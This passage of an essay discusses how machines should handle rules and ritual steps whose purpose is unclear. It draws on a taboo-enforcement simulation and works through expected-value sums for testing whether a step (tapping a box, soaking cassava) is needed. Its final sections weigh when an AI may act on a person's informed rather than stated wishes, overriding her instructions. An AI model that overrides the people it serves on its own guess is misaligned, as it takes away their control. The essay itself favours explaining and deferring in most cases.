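Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found another possible benefit. Eight simulated agents, each with its own neural network, collected berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent ate it, every berry became worth only 1 point to that agent, and the delay made it hard to learn which berry had caused the drop. Agents could also zap one another, in which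 case the zapper lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

One version of the simulation had no taboos. In another, the other agents saw an agent change colour when it ate the poisonous berry, and they earned 15 points for zapping it instead of losing 20. A third version added the same taboo on a harmless berry. Agents collected the most overall in the third version and the least in the first. Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between enforcing rules and obeying them. An agent that learns to punish one taboo can punish any other, so the pointless taboo gave the agents more practice. Better enforcement then taught everyone sooner which berries to avoid. But the researchers chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing offenders, so the simulation doesn't show that pointless rules would arise or be useful without that help.

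Both simulations suggest that a machine shouldn't assume a rule has no value just because it has no physical effect, though neither shows that any particular silly rule is worth keeping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn against ignoring the difference between silly rules and important ones. If a machine treats every rule as equally important and can't follow them all, it will compromise equally on each, when it should give up the dress code and keep the speed limit. It will also expect speed limits to vary from place to place as much as dress codes do.

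To tell a rule from a habit, the machine needs to see what happens when someone leaves out the step. The Awá mocked the man with the long arrows, and children protest when a puppet skips a step. In the experiments by Wynn and colleagues, language models often failed to use this kind of evidence.

Rules can also lapse. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of an "emergency vehicles only" sign that is still standing after the emergency has ended. A machine that knows what the sign was for can work out that it no longer applies. A silly rule has no such purpose to reason from, so the machine has to keep checking whether people still follow it and object when others don't.

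### When a step is worth testing

A machine that can't explain a step should first consider the worst that could happen without it. If someone could be seriously harmed, the machine should keep the step until it finds a safe way to test whether the step is needed. It should then consider whether anyone would object to leaving the step out. If neither consideration gives it a reason to keep the step, it can decide based on the time, effort and money the step takes.

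Suppose the machine puts the chance that the tap is needed at 0.71, the earlier estimate for an opaque box after one demonstration. Trying the door without a tap then scores 6.1 points less on average than tapping first. The trial has a 0.29 chance of showing that the tap is useless, which would save the machine 1 point on every later use. The expected gain is therefore 0.29 points per later use, so the trial is worthwhile if the machine expects to open at least 22 more boxes of this kind.

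In general, let q be the chance that the step is needed, s the saving each time the machine leaves out a useless step, L the loss on the trial if the step was needed after all, and n the number of uses, including the trial. The trial pays when

(1 − q) × s × n > q × L

For the box, s is 1 and L is 9, because a failed attempt scores −1 instead of 8. The table shows how the answer changes with the loss. The figure of 10,000 only illustrates a very large harm.

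| What happens if the step was needed | Chance that it is needed | Loss | Later uses before a trial pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine taps and tries again | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |
| The prize is gone | 0.71 | 9 | 22 |
| Somebody comes to lasting harm | 0.71 | 10,000 | About 24,500 |
| Somebody comes to lasting harm | 0.01 | 10,000 | 101 |

In the last row, this arithmetic is no longer a good guide. It measures lasting harm on the same scale as taps, so a one-in-a-hundred risk of that harm comes out as worth taking to save about a hundred taps. But the people harmed may not be the ones who save the time, and they may not accept the exchange. *World Health Organization estimates of the global and regional disease burden* lists konzo as irreversible, so a family that learns from a case of konzo that the soaking mattered can't undo the harm by soaking cassava for longer afterwards.

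The arithmetic also assumes that one trial is enough to show whether a step is needed. If leaving out a necessary step does visible harm only one time in 20, a single harmless trial lowers the chance that the step is needed from 0.71 to 0.70. After 20 harmless trials, the chance is still 0.47. For example, a trial soak in a wet year may reveal no harm from a shortcut that would be dangerous in a drought.

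A test that puts nobody at risk is better. The researchers on Idjwi measured the cyanide in the roots, so nobody had to eat them. A robot could try the door on an empty box, or look up how the latch works. Machines also have an advantage over people here, because a company with a thousand identical robots could have one try the box and pass the result to the others. Together they would reach 22 later uses almost at once. But a wrong conclusion would spread just as quickly, so the company should repeat the test before sharing the result.

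### Whose judgement decides

Sometimes the machine has good evidence that a step is useless, but the person it works for wants to keep it. The machine could follow her present wishes, or do what she would want if she had the same evidence.

One reason to follow her present wishes is that the machine knows so little about her. Her behaviour may fit a false belief and a real pleasure equally well, so a machine that acts on what she would want if she were better informed is acting on its own guess. That guess is hard to disprove, because nobody can observe what she would want. The machine may also be wrong about the step. An adviser who had tested a few roots on Idjwi could have confidently but wrongly told families there that their second week of processing was a waste. The tap also takes very little effort, and she doesn't owe the machine a justification for wanting her own box tapped in her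 own kitchen.

The argument for following her informed preference is that people usually ask for things as a means to something else. If a man asks a robot to stir white powder from a jar into his tea, not knowing that it is salt, the robot doesn't respect him by stirring it in when it can see what the jar contains. Someone who wants the tap only because she thinks the door would stick without it is in the same position, though she has much less to lose. The argument gets stronger as the stakes rise. A patient who insists that the robot wait for a lucky hour before bringing his heart tablets wants to stay alive, and waiting works against that.

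In most cases the machine can avoid choosing between her present and informed wishes by telling her that the door opens without the tap. If it shows her this five times and she says to skip the tap from now on, those wishes agree. They also agree if she watches and still wants the tap, and the machine should then tap without further argument. But if the machine raises the subject every morning, she may give in, and her agreement would then be poor evidence of what she prefers.

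The two views still give different answers when she refuses to look, can't follow the explanation, or isn't there to ask. In those cases the machine should keep a step that is quick and harmless, because keeping it wastes at most a little time, while leaving it out could override something she cares about. The machine has a better case for acting on her informed preference when the step puts her at risk, the evidence is strong, and she can reverse what the machine does.

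A cook's wishes count for less when other people bear the consequences. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* holds that an assistant people can steer towards their own preferences should not be able to harm others severely or permanently. The cook may have her robot tap every pot in the house, but she should not be able to make it halve the soaking time for cassava that her children will eat.

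Under this limit, the Awá man may have a robot make his long arrows with their bright feathers, since this does his neighbours no material harm. If silly rules help people judge whether others will still enforce the important ones, one exception would hardly matter, but thousands of machines ignoring silly rules might make that harder to judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this possibility, using self-driving cars as an example, and leave it for future research. They also ask whether robots that enforced silly rules would change what those rules mean to people.
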